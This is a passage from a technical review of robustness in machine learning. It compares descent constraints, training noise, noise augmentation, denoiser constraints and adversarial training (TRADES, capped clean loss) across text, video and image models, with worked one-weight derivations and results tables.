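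The second test corrupted the text itself, replacing each character with a random one with probability $p$ and deleting each word with the same probability. The slides show results for $p$ up to 0.3. A five-letter word survives intact with probability $(1-p)^6$, which is 53% at $p = 0.1$ and 12% at $p = 0.3$. The constrained RoBERTa was more accurate at every level tested.

This is stronger evidence, since spelling errors affect a model differently from noise on embeddings. Embedding noise blurs each token but leaves it in place, whereas a wrong letter often makes the model split the word into different tokens. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured this for five families of tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. At a corruption rate of 10%, each changed character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for each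 deleted word.

Robustness to one kind of noise doesn't always carry over to another. When Tao and colleagues trained sentence-embedding models on text with character errors, the models improved only on character errors. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues don't state which noise RoBERTa was trained on before the spelling test, so it isn't clear how much the test's spelling errors differed from that noise.

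### A generative model

The classifiers choose among two or three labels. To test a model that writes text, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with answers, at a training noise of 0.25. The constrained model predicted the next token more accurately than the ordinary one on noisy held-out examples, and almost as accurately on familiar inputs.

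They then compared the two models' answers on AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions, with GPT-5 as the judge. The score was a length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins after correcting for judges' preference for long answers. Without noise, the two models tied at 50%. At $\gamma = 1.5$, six times the training noise, the constrained model won 69.93%. In this test the noise also affected the tokens the models had just written, so errors could build up as an answer went on.

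A win rate shows which answer is better, but the better answer may still be poor. The paper prints one example at $\gamma = 1.5$, a request to list the parts of a reinforcement learning system that can learn to play Atari games. The ordinary model begins with a keyboard and a monitor, then repeats "a mouse" and "a moose". The constrained model writes coherent, fluent sentences about rules that reward an agent, but its answer isn't useful because it doesn't list the parts.

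AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a lead this large is very unlikely to be due to the particular instructions chosen. But the result appears to come from only one trained model of each kind. Llama 3.1 8B is also far smaller than today's leading models, and the paper doesn't test whether the benefit persists at their size.

### Other ways to prepare for noisy text

In all these experiments, the constrained and ordinary models were trained with the same noise. If the ordinary models had been trained on clean text, some of the benefit of noise would have looked like a benefit of the constraint. Noise alone can improve a language model considerably. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) added noise to embeddings only during fine-tuning, and LLaMA-2-7B's AlpacaEval score rose from 29.79% to 64.69%. The score was not corrected for length, so longer answers may explain part of the gain.

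Training on corrupted text can also bring large gains in robustness without any constraint on the layers. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on noisy text for sentiment classification. Its accuracy rose by 5%, 6% and 19% at corruption rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and its accuracy on clean text didn't change. A smaller Qwen model gained 13% on news classification at a corruption rate of 0.3, and its clean accuracy went from 67% to 68%.

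The gains are smaller on broader tests. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) corrupted instructions in six ways, including misspelling, shuffling and deleting words. The table compares models fine-tuned on clean instructions with models fine-tuned on corrupted ones. MMLU tests knowledge across 57 subjects, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model and test | Share corrupted in training | Clean test: without, with corruption in training | Corrupted test: without, with corruption in training |
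|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 100% | 65.8, 66.0 | 60.7, 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | 100% | 78.1, 78.6 | 71.4, 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BBH | 100% | 81.8, 81.7 | 70.1, 70.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BBH | 50% | 66.8, 67.0 | 50.6, 54.8 |

Clean accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly in three of the four rows and fell by 0.1 points in the other. On corrupted instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gained half a point, no more than the variation between runs. Qwen gained 4.2 points, but it had scored 54.9 on the corrupted test before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on clean instructions had made it less robust, and including corrupted ones prevented this.

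A trade-off is least likely when the altered input still fully determines the correct answer. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) split words into tokens in unusual ways. A model that normally reads "revolution" as one token might receive "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". Such splits keep every letter, but they reduced the accuracy of a small Llama model by 29.8%. After fine-tuning on random splits, the model had almost constant accuracy across all levels of splitting, with no loss on normal text. Strong embedding noise, by contrast, can destroy some of the information a classifier needs.

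*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) describes a method that prompts the model to correct a garbled instruction, up to five times, before answering it. Alajrami and colleagues report that this worked better on classification tasks than combining the answers to several versions of an instruction or training the model to represent clean and corrupted versions alike. The method resembles looking up the nearest embedding, and it leaves the trained network unchanged.

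The closest rival among regularisers may be the one that Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, propose. It favours networks whose outputs agree on an input $X$ and a noisy version of it,

$$Y=\rho X+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is random noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. Descent constraints limit the path that the layers take, whereas this regulariser directly rewards a stable output. Haris and colleagues report that it shortened training by about 35% on algorithmic tasks and 75% on predicting the next token, but they don't report accuracy on shifted inputs.

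None of these results shows whether descent constraints are better or worse than the alternatives, because the models, tasks and noise differ. A direct comparison would train RoBERTa on noisy IMDb embeddings with each method and give each the same amount of tuning.

### New topics and genres

Every test of descent constraints on text corrupts inputs from the same source as the training data. A classifier trained on film reviews may instead receive well-written reviews of kitchen appliances. These contain no noise to remove, but words that signalled a good film may mean something else or never appear.

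Descent constraints might not help with such a shift, and they could do harm. They require even the first layers to predict the label, and those layers may be able to do so only from simple cues such as single words. Such cues often stop predicting the label in a new genre. This conjecture is easy to test on MNLI, which includes a second evaluation set from genres absent from its training data. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues don't report separate results for that set.

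Some regularisers help when the task changes. *TextReg* (2026) studies automatic prompt improvement, in which a program rewrites a model's instructions to raise accuracy on certain source tasks. Without a regulariser, the prompt grew from 41 to 351 tokens and ended up less accurate on OOD data than the original. A regulariser that discouraged needless growth kept the prompt at 135 to 160 tokens and improved OOD accuracy by 5.0 points at the last step. Another method produced prompts that were just as short but less accurate on OOD data, so length alone doesn't explain the gain.

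## How does the amount of training noise move the trade-off?

Most of the comparisons so far used a single level of training noise. More training noise usually improves results on very noisy inputs and worsens them on clean ones, and a constraint tends to do the same. A constraint may therefore look more or less useful depending on how much noise the training already included.

### A model with one weight

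Suppose a model has to recover a number $x$, which has mean 0 and variance 1, from a copy with random noise added. The model has a single weight $w$ and multiplies whatever it receives by it. If the noise has variance $s$, the mean squared error is

$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 s .$$

The first term is the error from shrinking the signal, and the second is the noise that gets through. Training with noise of variance $t$ minimises the same expression with $t$ in place of $s$, which gives $w = 1/(1+t)$. The table shows the test error for three amounts of training noise:

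| Training noise $t$ | Weight $w$ | $s=0$ | $s=0.25$ | $s=0.5$ | $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Since $x$ has variance 1, a noise variance of 0.25 is a noise level $\gamma$ of 0.5 in the earlier notation.

The robustness curves of the first two models cross where $s = 0.04 + 0.64s$, at $s \approx 0.11$. Those of the second and third cross at $s \approx 0.54$. For any two weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the crossing point is at

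$$s = \frac{2}{w_1+w_2}-1,$$

which always lies between the two training noise variances. In this model, then, extra training noise helps at every test noise above the higher training level and hurts at every test noise below the lower one.

Adding more training noise also has diminishing returns. Going from $t=0$ to $t=0.25$ raises the clean error by 0.04 and lowers the error at $s=1$ by 0.32. By the break-even formula, this lowers the average error if more than 11% of inputs have noise of variance 1 and the rest are clean. Going from $t=0.25$ to $t=1$ raises the clean error by another 0.21 and lowers the error at $s=1$ by only 0.18, so the threshold rises to 54%. These shares match the crossing points because the error depends only on the average noise variance of the test inputs.

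Training at the wrong level costs

$$\frac{(s-t)^2}{(1+t)^2(1+s)}$$

more than training at the test level. Too little noise is the worse mistake. A model trained on clean data and tested at $s=1$ has an excess error of 0.5, while one trained at $t=1$ and tested on clean data has an excess of 0.25.

### Noise as a penalty on steep slopes

With training noise, the one-weight model minimises $(1-w)^2 + t\,w^2$. The second term is a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, and the noise variance is its fixed weight. In 1995 Christopher Bishop showed that something similar holds for neural networks. For squared loss and weak noise of variance $t$ on each input, training on noisy inputs is approximately the same as minimising

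$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] + t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\big],$$

where $\nabla f$ collects the slopes of the network's output with respect to each input. The noise thus acts as a regulariser that favours outputs that change little when the input changes. The expansion also contains a term for the curvature of $f$, but this drops out near the best fit. For a linear model the result is exact at any noise strength. For a deep network under strong noise, it is only a rough guide.

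If noise is already a smoothness penalty, a second smoothness penalty should add less as the noise grows. Adding $0.25\,w^2$ to the one-weight model's training loss gives $w = 1/(1+t+0.25)$, with these errors:

| Training noise $t$ | Clean error: without, with penalty | Error at $s=1$: without, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.04 | 1.00, 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.04, 0.11 | 0.68, 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.31 | 0.50, 0.51 |

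The penalty reduces the error at $s=1$ by 0.32 when there is no training noise, by 0.12 at $t=0.25$ and not at all at $t=1$, but it raises the clean error in all three cases. With clean training data, the constraint $w^2 \le 0.64$ has a multiplier of 0.25 and gives the same result as the penalty. Once $t$ reaches 0.25, the training noise alone keeps $w$ within the limit, so the constraint, unlike the penalty, has no effect.

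Descent constraints restrict the losses of successive layers, not the slope of the output. If they still made networks robust mainly by making them smoother, their advantage should shrink as training noise increases.

Some regularisers are meant to replace training noise altogether. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, give two reasons for wanting this: high-dimensional inputs need many noisy copies, and strong noise lowers clean accuracy. Their training loss for an input $x$ with correct output $y$ is

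$$L(f(x),y) + a\,L\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x+v)],\,y\big),$$

where $a$ is a fixed weight and a formula approximates the average output over the noise $v$, so that no sampling is necessary. On small image classifiers, they report as much robustness as from adding between 3 and 21 times as much noisy data. However, the second term depends on the average output and ignores how widely the outputs scatter. For the one-weight model the average output is just $wx$, so this term would give no reason to lower $w$ at all. The method can only work through the network's nonlinear parts.

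### How strong, and on how many images?

Developers have long added random noise to training images. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) compared noise over the whole image with noise in one randomly placed square. The table gives their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Corruption error is the average error over 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, relative to ordinary training:

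| Training images | Clean accuracy | Corruption error | Same, without the noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 96.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise everywhere | 94.1% | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| Noise in a square | 96.6% | 0.797 | 0.858 |

Noise over the whole image lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and helped almost only against other kinds of noise. Noise in a square improved all three measures, even though it was up to ten times as strong. Lopes and colleagues suggest that a network trained with noise everywhere learns to ignore fine detail, because the noise makes it unreliable, and so loses useful information. If part of the image stays clean, the network can still use the detail there. Their tests with filtered images support this explanation, since the network trained on noisy squares classified images that contained only fine detail about as well as the ordinary network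 did.

The improvement in clean accuracy didn't extend to every network. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a 50-layer network scored 76.4% with ordinary training, 75.6% with noise over the whole image and 76.0% with noisy squares. A 200-layer network lost no clean accuracy with either kind of noise at the chosen settings. When Lopes and colleagues doubled the maximum strength of the whole-image noise, the 200-layer network lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy, and its corruption error fell only from 0.795 to 0.784.

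Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, added noise to only half of each training batch. They fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer network on ImageNet, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.9%, while average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, or from 42.3% to 47.1% when the noise corruptions are excluded. The gain on corrupted images therefore offsets the loss on clean ones when about 2% of test images are corrupted, or 4% without the noise types. This is a much better trade-off than adding noise to every CIFAR-10 image gives.

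Earlier attempts had found little or no such benefit. Rusak and colleagues point out that some had used far stronger noise, while another had drawn a random strength for every image, so no images were reliably clean. In their tests, training with one well-chosen strength gave higher accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions (47.1%) than training with a mixture of five weaker ones (45.2%). They also trained a small generator to produce the noise that caused the classifier to make the most errors, with each pixel's noise drawn independently. Training the classifier against this noise raised accuracy on corrupted images to 51.1%, with clean accuracy at 76.0%.

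The strength of the noise and the share of noisy images are therefore separate choices, although in the one-weight model only their product matters. If a share $p$ of the examples has noise of variance $t$, training gives the same weight as noise of variance $pt$ on every example. With $t=1$ and only 10% of examples noisy, the error at $s=1$ falls from 1 to 0.83, a third of the improvement from making all of them noisy. A deep network can do better because it can learn to process noisy and clean images differently.

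In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, varying both the strength of the noise and the share of training images that received it. They used standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and shares from 0% to 100%, and trained the network ten times for each setting. Clean accuracy hardly changed with the share at 0.1, but declined as the share grew at 0.3 and 0.5. Adding noise to just 5% of training images greatly improved accuracy on noisy test images, and the benefit levelled off at about 10%. The paper gives clearer figures for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully dark or fully bright. When this noise affected a fifth of the pixels, a network trained on clean images scored about 25%, while one trained with 10 to 20% of its images corrupted scored about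 91%. Even with every training image corrupted, clean accuracy was about 91%, compared with 92% for weaker noise.

These tests used the same noise strength as training, so they are in-distribution by the definition used here and don't show whether a network trained at 0.1 withstands noise at 0.5. They also can't support the conclusion that 0.5 is too strong. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues base that conclusion partly on networks trained at 0.5 being less accurate on noisy images, but those networks were also tested with the strongest noise. In the one-weight model, the error when training and test noise match rises from 0.2 at $t=0.25$ to 0.5 at $t=1$, even though the weight is the best possible one for each test.

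### Denoisers at the wrong noise level

A denoiser trained at a single noise level often does badly at others. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, reduce this problem with a constraint that holds exactly, by construction. They require that for any positive $a$ and any $b$,

$$f(ay+b) = a f(y)+b ,$$

where $y$ is the noisy image. Changing the contrast or brightness of the input then changes the output in the same way and has no other effect. To enforce this, they subtract the image's mean, divide by its standard deviation, run any network on the result and reverse both steps. They prove that every function with this property has this form, so the procedure excludes nothing else, and it added no measurable time on a graphics processor.

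When the training and test noise matched, the constraint cost little. The table gives the PSNR in dB for DnCNN, a convolutional denoiser, on 12 standard test images, with noise measured on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255:

| Noise in training and testing | Ordinary | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.92 | 34.77 |
| 25 | 30.50 | 30.43 |
| 50 | 27.17 | 27.22 |

Saied and Fleuret found that, for DnCNN and two transformers, the ordinary networks deteriorated when the test noise didn't match the training noise, while the constrained ones stayed stable. In one test, denoisers trained at noise level 10 filled in missing pixels step by step, starting from pure noise about 25 times as strong. The constrained network reached 23.87 dB and the ordinary one 6.08 dB, or RMSEs of about 0.06 and 0.50 on a scale of 0 to 1.

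In these experiments, training with too little noise did less harm than training with too much, the opposite of the result in the one-weight model. Saied and Fleuret's explanation is that after normalisation, the difficulty of an image patch depends mainly on its ratio of signal to noise. At noise level 10, a smooth patch whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 10 is about as hard to clean as a textured patch with a standard deviation of 50 at noise level 50. Training at level 10 therefore already includes many hard patches. But training at level 50 misses many of the easy patches found at level 10. The textured patch has a ratio of 5 at level 10, and to reach that ratio at level 50 a patch would need a standard deviation of 250, which is impossible for pixel values between 0 and 255. Saied and Fleuret found that the usual range of difficulties at training level 10 covered 88% of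 patches at test level 50, while the range at training level 50 covered only 19% of patches at test level 10.

The constraint is useful only in a flexible network. The one-weight model already scales its output with its input, but it applies the same weight to every input, so it can't benefit from the variety in its training data.

Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction*, show how far a small mismatch can change a comparison between methods. They had an AI coding agent implement and tune 26 ways of reconstructing CT images, then ranked them on simulated breast scans without noise. Next they added mild noise to the test scans, about 1 to 2% along the thickest path through the breast, and finally they retrained the trainable methods on scans with the same noise. The score is the share of the error of filtered back-projection that a method removes,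 with a minimum of 0:

| Method | Clean scans | Noisy scans, trained on clean | Noisy scans, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised denoiser | 0.895 | 0.000 | 0.958 |
| ITNet (learned steps that use the scanner model) | 0.893 | 0.578 | 0.938 |
| Learned primal-dual (also uses the scanner model) | 0.723 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| Hand-designed smoothing | 0.276 | 0.842 | 0.842 |

Filtered back-projection itself gets worse with noise, so scores can be compared within a column of noisy scans but not between clean and noisy scans. The rankings on clean and noisy scans were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.04 (1 would mean the same order). After retraining, the correlation was 0.61. Maier and colleagues say in one place that retraining "largely" restored the ranking and in another that it partly did. The second description is more accurate, because a correlation of 0.61 accounts for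 only 37% of the variation in ranks.

The best method on clean scans thus failed because it had been trained without noise, and retraining with noise corrected this. But Maier and colleagues don't report how the retrained methods perform on clean scans, so the study can't show how much the added noise hurt performance on them. They also tested only one noise level and reused the settings they had chosen for clean data.

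In the same study, one constraint reduced robustness. Maier and colleagues ran two diffusion-based methods with and without a strict requirement that the image fit the scanner model. On clean scans, the requirement raised the scores from 0.269 to 0.512 and from 0 to 0.269. On noisy scans, the versions without it scored 0.662 and 0.635, while the versions with it scored 0, even after retraining. The requirement suits exact measurements, but it forces any noise in them into the image.

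### Descent constraints in video, from no noise to 0.15

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues trained their video denoisers at five noise levels, with 21 combinations of model, depth and dataset at each. Across these 105 settings, the constrained network has the lower average RMSE in 74:

| Training noise $\gamma_{\text{train}}$ | Test levels that are ID, of 9 | Constrained network better, of 21 | Median change in RMSE |
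|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | −0.49 |
| 0.09 | 2 | 13 | −0.16 |
| 0.11 | 3 | 12 | −0.07 |
| 0.13 | 3 | 17 | −0.38 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 17 | −0.82 |

The constraint's advantage is moderate without training noise, almost disappears at a noise level of 0.11 and is largest at 0.15. The increase from 0.11 to 0.15 may come from the tuning at 0.15 described earlier, since settings that suit 0.15 should suit 0.13 fairly well and the lower levels less. But the tuning can't explain why the constraint had a larger advantage at 0 than at 0.09 or 0.11. Without training noise, the network had no other protection against noise, so the constraint may have had more to contribute, as in the one-weight model.

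Chance could also produce much of this pattern. The 21 settings at each level share datasets and architectures, so they are not independent tests. One of the 15 favourable results at zero noise is doubtful because the Vision Transformer's figures for Avenue and ShanghaiTech agree to three decimal places, for both the constrained and the ordinary network, which looks like a copying error. The dip remains when the failed runs described earlier are excluded, with the constrained network better in 75%, 65%, 63%, 79% and 81% of settings as the noise rises.

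Depth made a clearer difference for the Unrolled Transformer (UT). Across all noise levels and datasets, the constrained version had the lower average in 14 of 15 settings with three layers, 9 of 15 with five layers, and 5 of 15 with seven layers. At training noise levels of 0.09 and 0.11, the seven-layer constrained version was worse on all three datasets.

Training noise affected the results much more than the constraint did. Raising it from 0 to 0.15 lowered the ordinary networks' average RMSE in 18 of 21 cases, by a median of 4.0. The constrained networks improved in all 21, by a median of 4.6. At any one noise level, the constraint's median effect was less than 1. The three ordinary networks that got worse were all DUST networks with five or seven layers. One of them, five-layer DUST on Avenue, is Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues' main example of a large gain from the constraint, which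 cut its average RMSE from 28.3 to 14.7 at a noise level of 0.15. The three-layer ordinary network reached 15.3 on the same data, so using three layers instead of five would have given nearly all of that gain without the constraint.

These averages mix ID and OOD test levels in proportions that change with the training noise, so they can't show where along the robustness curve the constraint helps. For example, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues present seven-layer UT on ShanghaiTech, at a training noise of 0.09, as a case in which the constrained network is worse at low test noise and better at high test noise. Its average is worse, at 16.3 against 13.6 for the ordinary network, because the losses outweigh the gains over the levels they tested.

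### Descent constraints in text, from no noise to 1.0

For text classifiers the training noise ranged from 0 to 1.0. The table shows how much the constraint changed average accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from the areas under the robustness curves as before. The UT row averages over four depths:

| Model and task | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, IMDb | +7.3 | +4.4 | +7.2 | +3.5 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
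| RoBERTa, MNLI | −0.6 | +1.9 | +2.7 | +2.1 | +2.4 | +1.4 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | −1.3 | +0.3 | +2.6 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.2 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| UT, MNLI | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The constrained model has the larger area in 57 of 72 settings and ties in three, counting each UT depth separately and including IMDb. But the effect of training noise varies by model. The constrained RoBERTa's advantage on film reviews tends to shrink as the noise increases, and so does the constrained UT's very small advantage on sentence pairs, as one would expect if noise and the constraint had the same effect. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues also show a UT on IMDb whose gap was largest without training noise. In the appendix, this is clear only for the three-layer version, which gained 0.6 points at zero noise and at most 0.25 at the other levels.

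DistilBERT, by contrast, did slightly worse with constraints than without them on both tasks when trained on clean text, and the constrained version did better only when trained with some noise. On IMDb, raising the training noise from 0 to 1.0 increased the average accuracy of the ordinary DistilBERT by 6.9 points and that of the constrained one by 10.3. According to Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues, the constrained model gained accuracy at high test noise and lost a little at low test noise, which was a better trade-off than the ordinary model's. They note that the effect of training noise isn't uniform but don't explain why.

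As with video, the amount of training noise mostly mattered more than the constraint. On MNLI, increasing the noise from 0 to 1.0 raised the ordinary DistilBERT's average by 17 points and the ordinary RoBERTa's by 11, while the constraint never added more than 2.7 points to either. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDb, which averaged about 90% when trained on clean reviews with the constraint. The ordinary model averaged less than that at every training level up to 0.8 and overtook it only at 1.0, with 91%. That would be a strong reason to use the constraint when a developer can't tell in advance how noisy the inputs will be.

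This is a single case, however, and the ordinary RoBERTa's results are erratic. Its average fell from 85% to 82% when the training noise rose from 0.2 to 0.4, then returned to 85% at 0.6. Each figure is already the best of five runs, so a difference of about 3 points between two models may just be variation between runs.

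## What does protection against worst-case perturbations cost?

Random noise rarely produces the small change that harms a network most, but an attacker searches for that change. The standard defence is to run the same search during training and teach the network to answer correctly on the inputs it finds. This protects against attacks far better than training with random noise does, but it usually lowers clean accuracy more. Another defence limits how much the network's output can change when its input changes in any direction.

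### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training puts the worst-case loss from the first section inside the training problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+r),y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation looks for the change $r$ that most damages the current network, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ to withstand it. For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

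1. It gives each image a small random change.
2. It works out for every pixel whether a higher or lower value would raise the loss, moves the pixel one small step that way, and pulls it back if it has moved more than $\varepsilon$ in total. It repeats this perhaps ten times.
3. It changes the weights slightly to lower the loss on the resulting images.

Each repetition in step 2 takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so ten repetitions make training take about eleven times as much computation. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is $\varepsilon = 0.031$.

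An attack can miss the worst-case perturbation, so accuracy under that attack is only an upper limit on true robustness. Croce and Hein retested 49 defences in 2020 with a stronger set of attacks, as Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) recount in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. All but one did worse than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points.

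### Natural error and boundary error

A network gets an attacked input wrong in one of two cases. Either it already misclassifies the clean input, so the attacker need not do anything, or it classifies the clean input correctly but a decision boundary lies within reach. The cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

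$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}},$$

where the robust error is the error under attack, the natural error is the error on clean inputs, and the boundary error is the share of inputs in the second case. Their accuracies for large networks on CIFAR-10 give this split:

| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changes under random noise | 5.4% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
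| Adversarial training | 12.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| TRADES, $w=1$ | 11.4% | 39.5% | 50.9% |
| TRADES, $w=6$ | 15.1% | 28.3% | 43.4% |

An ordinary network had a natural error of 4.7%. A network trained with the noise penalty was almost as accurate but had almost no protection against worst-case perturbations, because random perturbations seldom point towards the nearby decision boundary.

TRADES is the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from the split. Training can't lower the boundary error directly, since a count of inputs doesn't change smoothly with the weights. They replace it with the largest disagreement between the network's outputs on an input and on its neighbours:

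$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y) + w\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),f(x+r)\big)\Big]$$

The fixed weight $w$, written as $1/\lambda$ in the TRADES paper, makes this a regulariser. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs, and the second pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Because the second term doesn't use the label $y$, TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images.

A small example shows how $w$ trades natural accuracy for robustness. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ whose labels alternate. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but every point is within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. As $w$ grows, TRADES moves from the first classifier to the second. The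 example is extreme because a small change can alter the correct answer, which Yang and colleagues found to be rare in photographs.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of $w$ with an 18-layer network. The last column applies the break-even formula to each increase in $w$. With this split, the formula reduces to the rise in natural error divided by the fall in boundary error:

| Increase in $w$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
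|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 91.3% to 89.6% | 26.5% to 37.7% | 14% |
| 0.2 to 1 | 89.6% to 87.0% | 37.7% to 44.7% | 27% |
| 1 to 2 | 87.0% to 85.2% | 44.7% to 48.2% | 34% |
| 2 to 5 | 85.2% to 81.7% | 48.2% to 50.6% | 59% |

Each additional point of robustness thus requires giving up more clean accuracy than the last. The last increase is worthwhile only if more than half of all inputs are attacks, or if errors under attack do more harm than errors on clean inputs. On MNIST, going from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised accuracy under attack by 4.6 points.

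The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two settings. Under a strong gradient attack, the large network with $w=6$ scored 56.6% and the one with $w=1$ scored 49.1%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, they scored 81.2% and 84.0%. Accuracy under an attack that seldom succeeds mostly reflects clean accuracy, so it favours the less protected network.

### Capping the clean loss

With TRADES, a developer who can't accept less than a certain clean accuracy has to try values of $w$ until one works. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, state the requirement directly. They look for the most robust network among those whose clean loss is at most $b$:

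$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+r),y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le b$$

The method puts a multiplier $\lambda$ on the cap and updates it in the same way as the multipliers for descent constraints. In one CIFAR-10 run, the clean loss began above the cap, so $\lambda$ rose and shifted training towards clean images. After several passes through the data, the network met the cap. The multiplier then fell, and training could focus on attacked images.

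If the multiplier method solves the problem exactly, tightening the cap on clean loss by a small amount $\Delta$ raises the lowest achievable adversarial loss by about $\lambda\Delta$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier's value at the solution. With $\lambda = 2$, lowering the cap by 0.01 raises adversarial loss by about 0.02. If $\lambda$ is zero, the most robust network already meets the cap, so the cap does not raise adversarial loss.

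Robey and colleagues also bound the price. Take any classifier $g$ with no clean loss at all, and let $A(g)$ be its adversarial loss. The solution minimises the Lagrangian, so the Lagrangian's value there can't exceed its value at $g$, which is $A(g)-\lambda b$. That minimum value is the best achievable adversarial loss, which can't be negative. Hence

$$\lambda \le \frac{A(g)}{b}.$$

Clean accuracy can therefore require giving up a lot of robustness only when the cap is tight or every perfectly accurate classifier is fragile. This trade-off is measured in units of loss, which don't convert directly into percentage points of accuracy.

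The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an 18-layer network under a 20-step attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| Cap $b=0.5$ | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Cap $b=0.8$ | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| Cap $b=1.0$ | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed $\lambda=0.1$, no cap | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed $\lambda=1.0$, no cap | 84.5% | 45.8% |

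The capped networks do better than TRADES here, but Zhang and colleagues got better results from TRADES with a network of the same depth. Their version with $w=2$ reached 85.2% clean accuracy and 48.2% accuracy under attack. A cap of 0.8 gives the same clean accuracy and about 2 points more under attack, though the two groups may not have used identical attacks.

The figures from Robey and colleagues give only weak support to their claim that the changing multiplier makes their method robust. A fixed weight of 0.1 gives higher accuracy than the cap of 0.5, both on clean images and under attack. Compared with the cap of 0.8, it is 1.4 points more accurate on clean images and 0.6 points less accurate under attack. Much of the improvement over plain adversarial training must therefore come from something the capped and fixed-weight versions share. This may be their search for perturbations,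 which adds random noise to each step so that training covers a range of damaging changes instead of a single one. Oddly, raising the fixed weight on clean loss to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy. The cap is still useful because the developer doesn't have to search for a weight.

A developer with a security requirement may prefer to minimise the clean loss subject to a cap on the adversarial loss, as Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) do in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, rather than the reverse. Where the two problems have the same solution, their multipliers are reciprocals, because minimising $A+\lambda C$ is the same as minimising $C+A/\lambda$, where $A$ is the adversarial loss and $C$ is the clean loss. Chamon and Ribeiro also suggest drawing the attack size at random, with small attacks more common than large ones, so that accuracy falls gradually as attacks grow.

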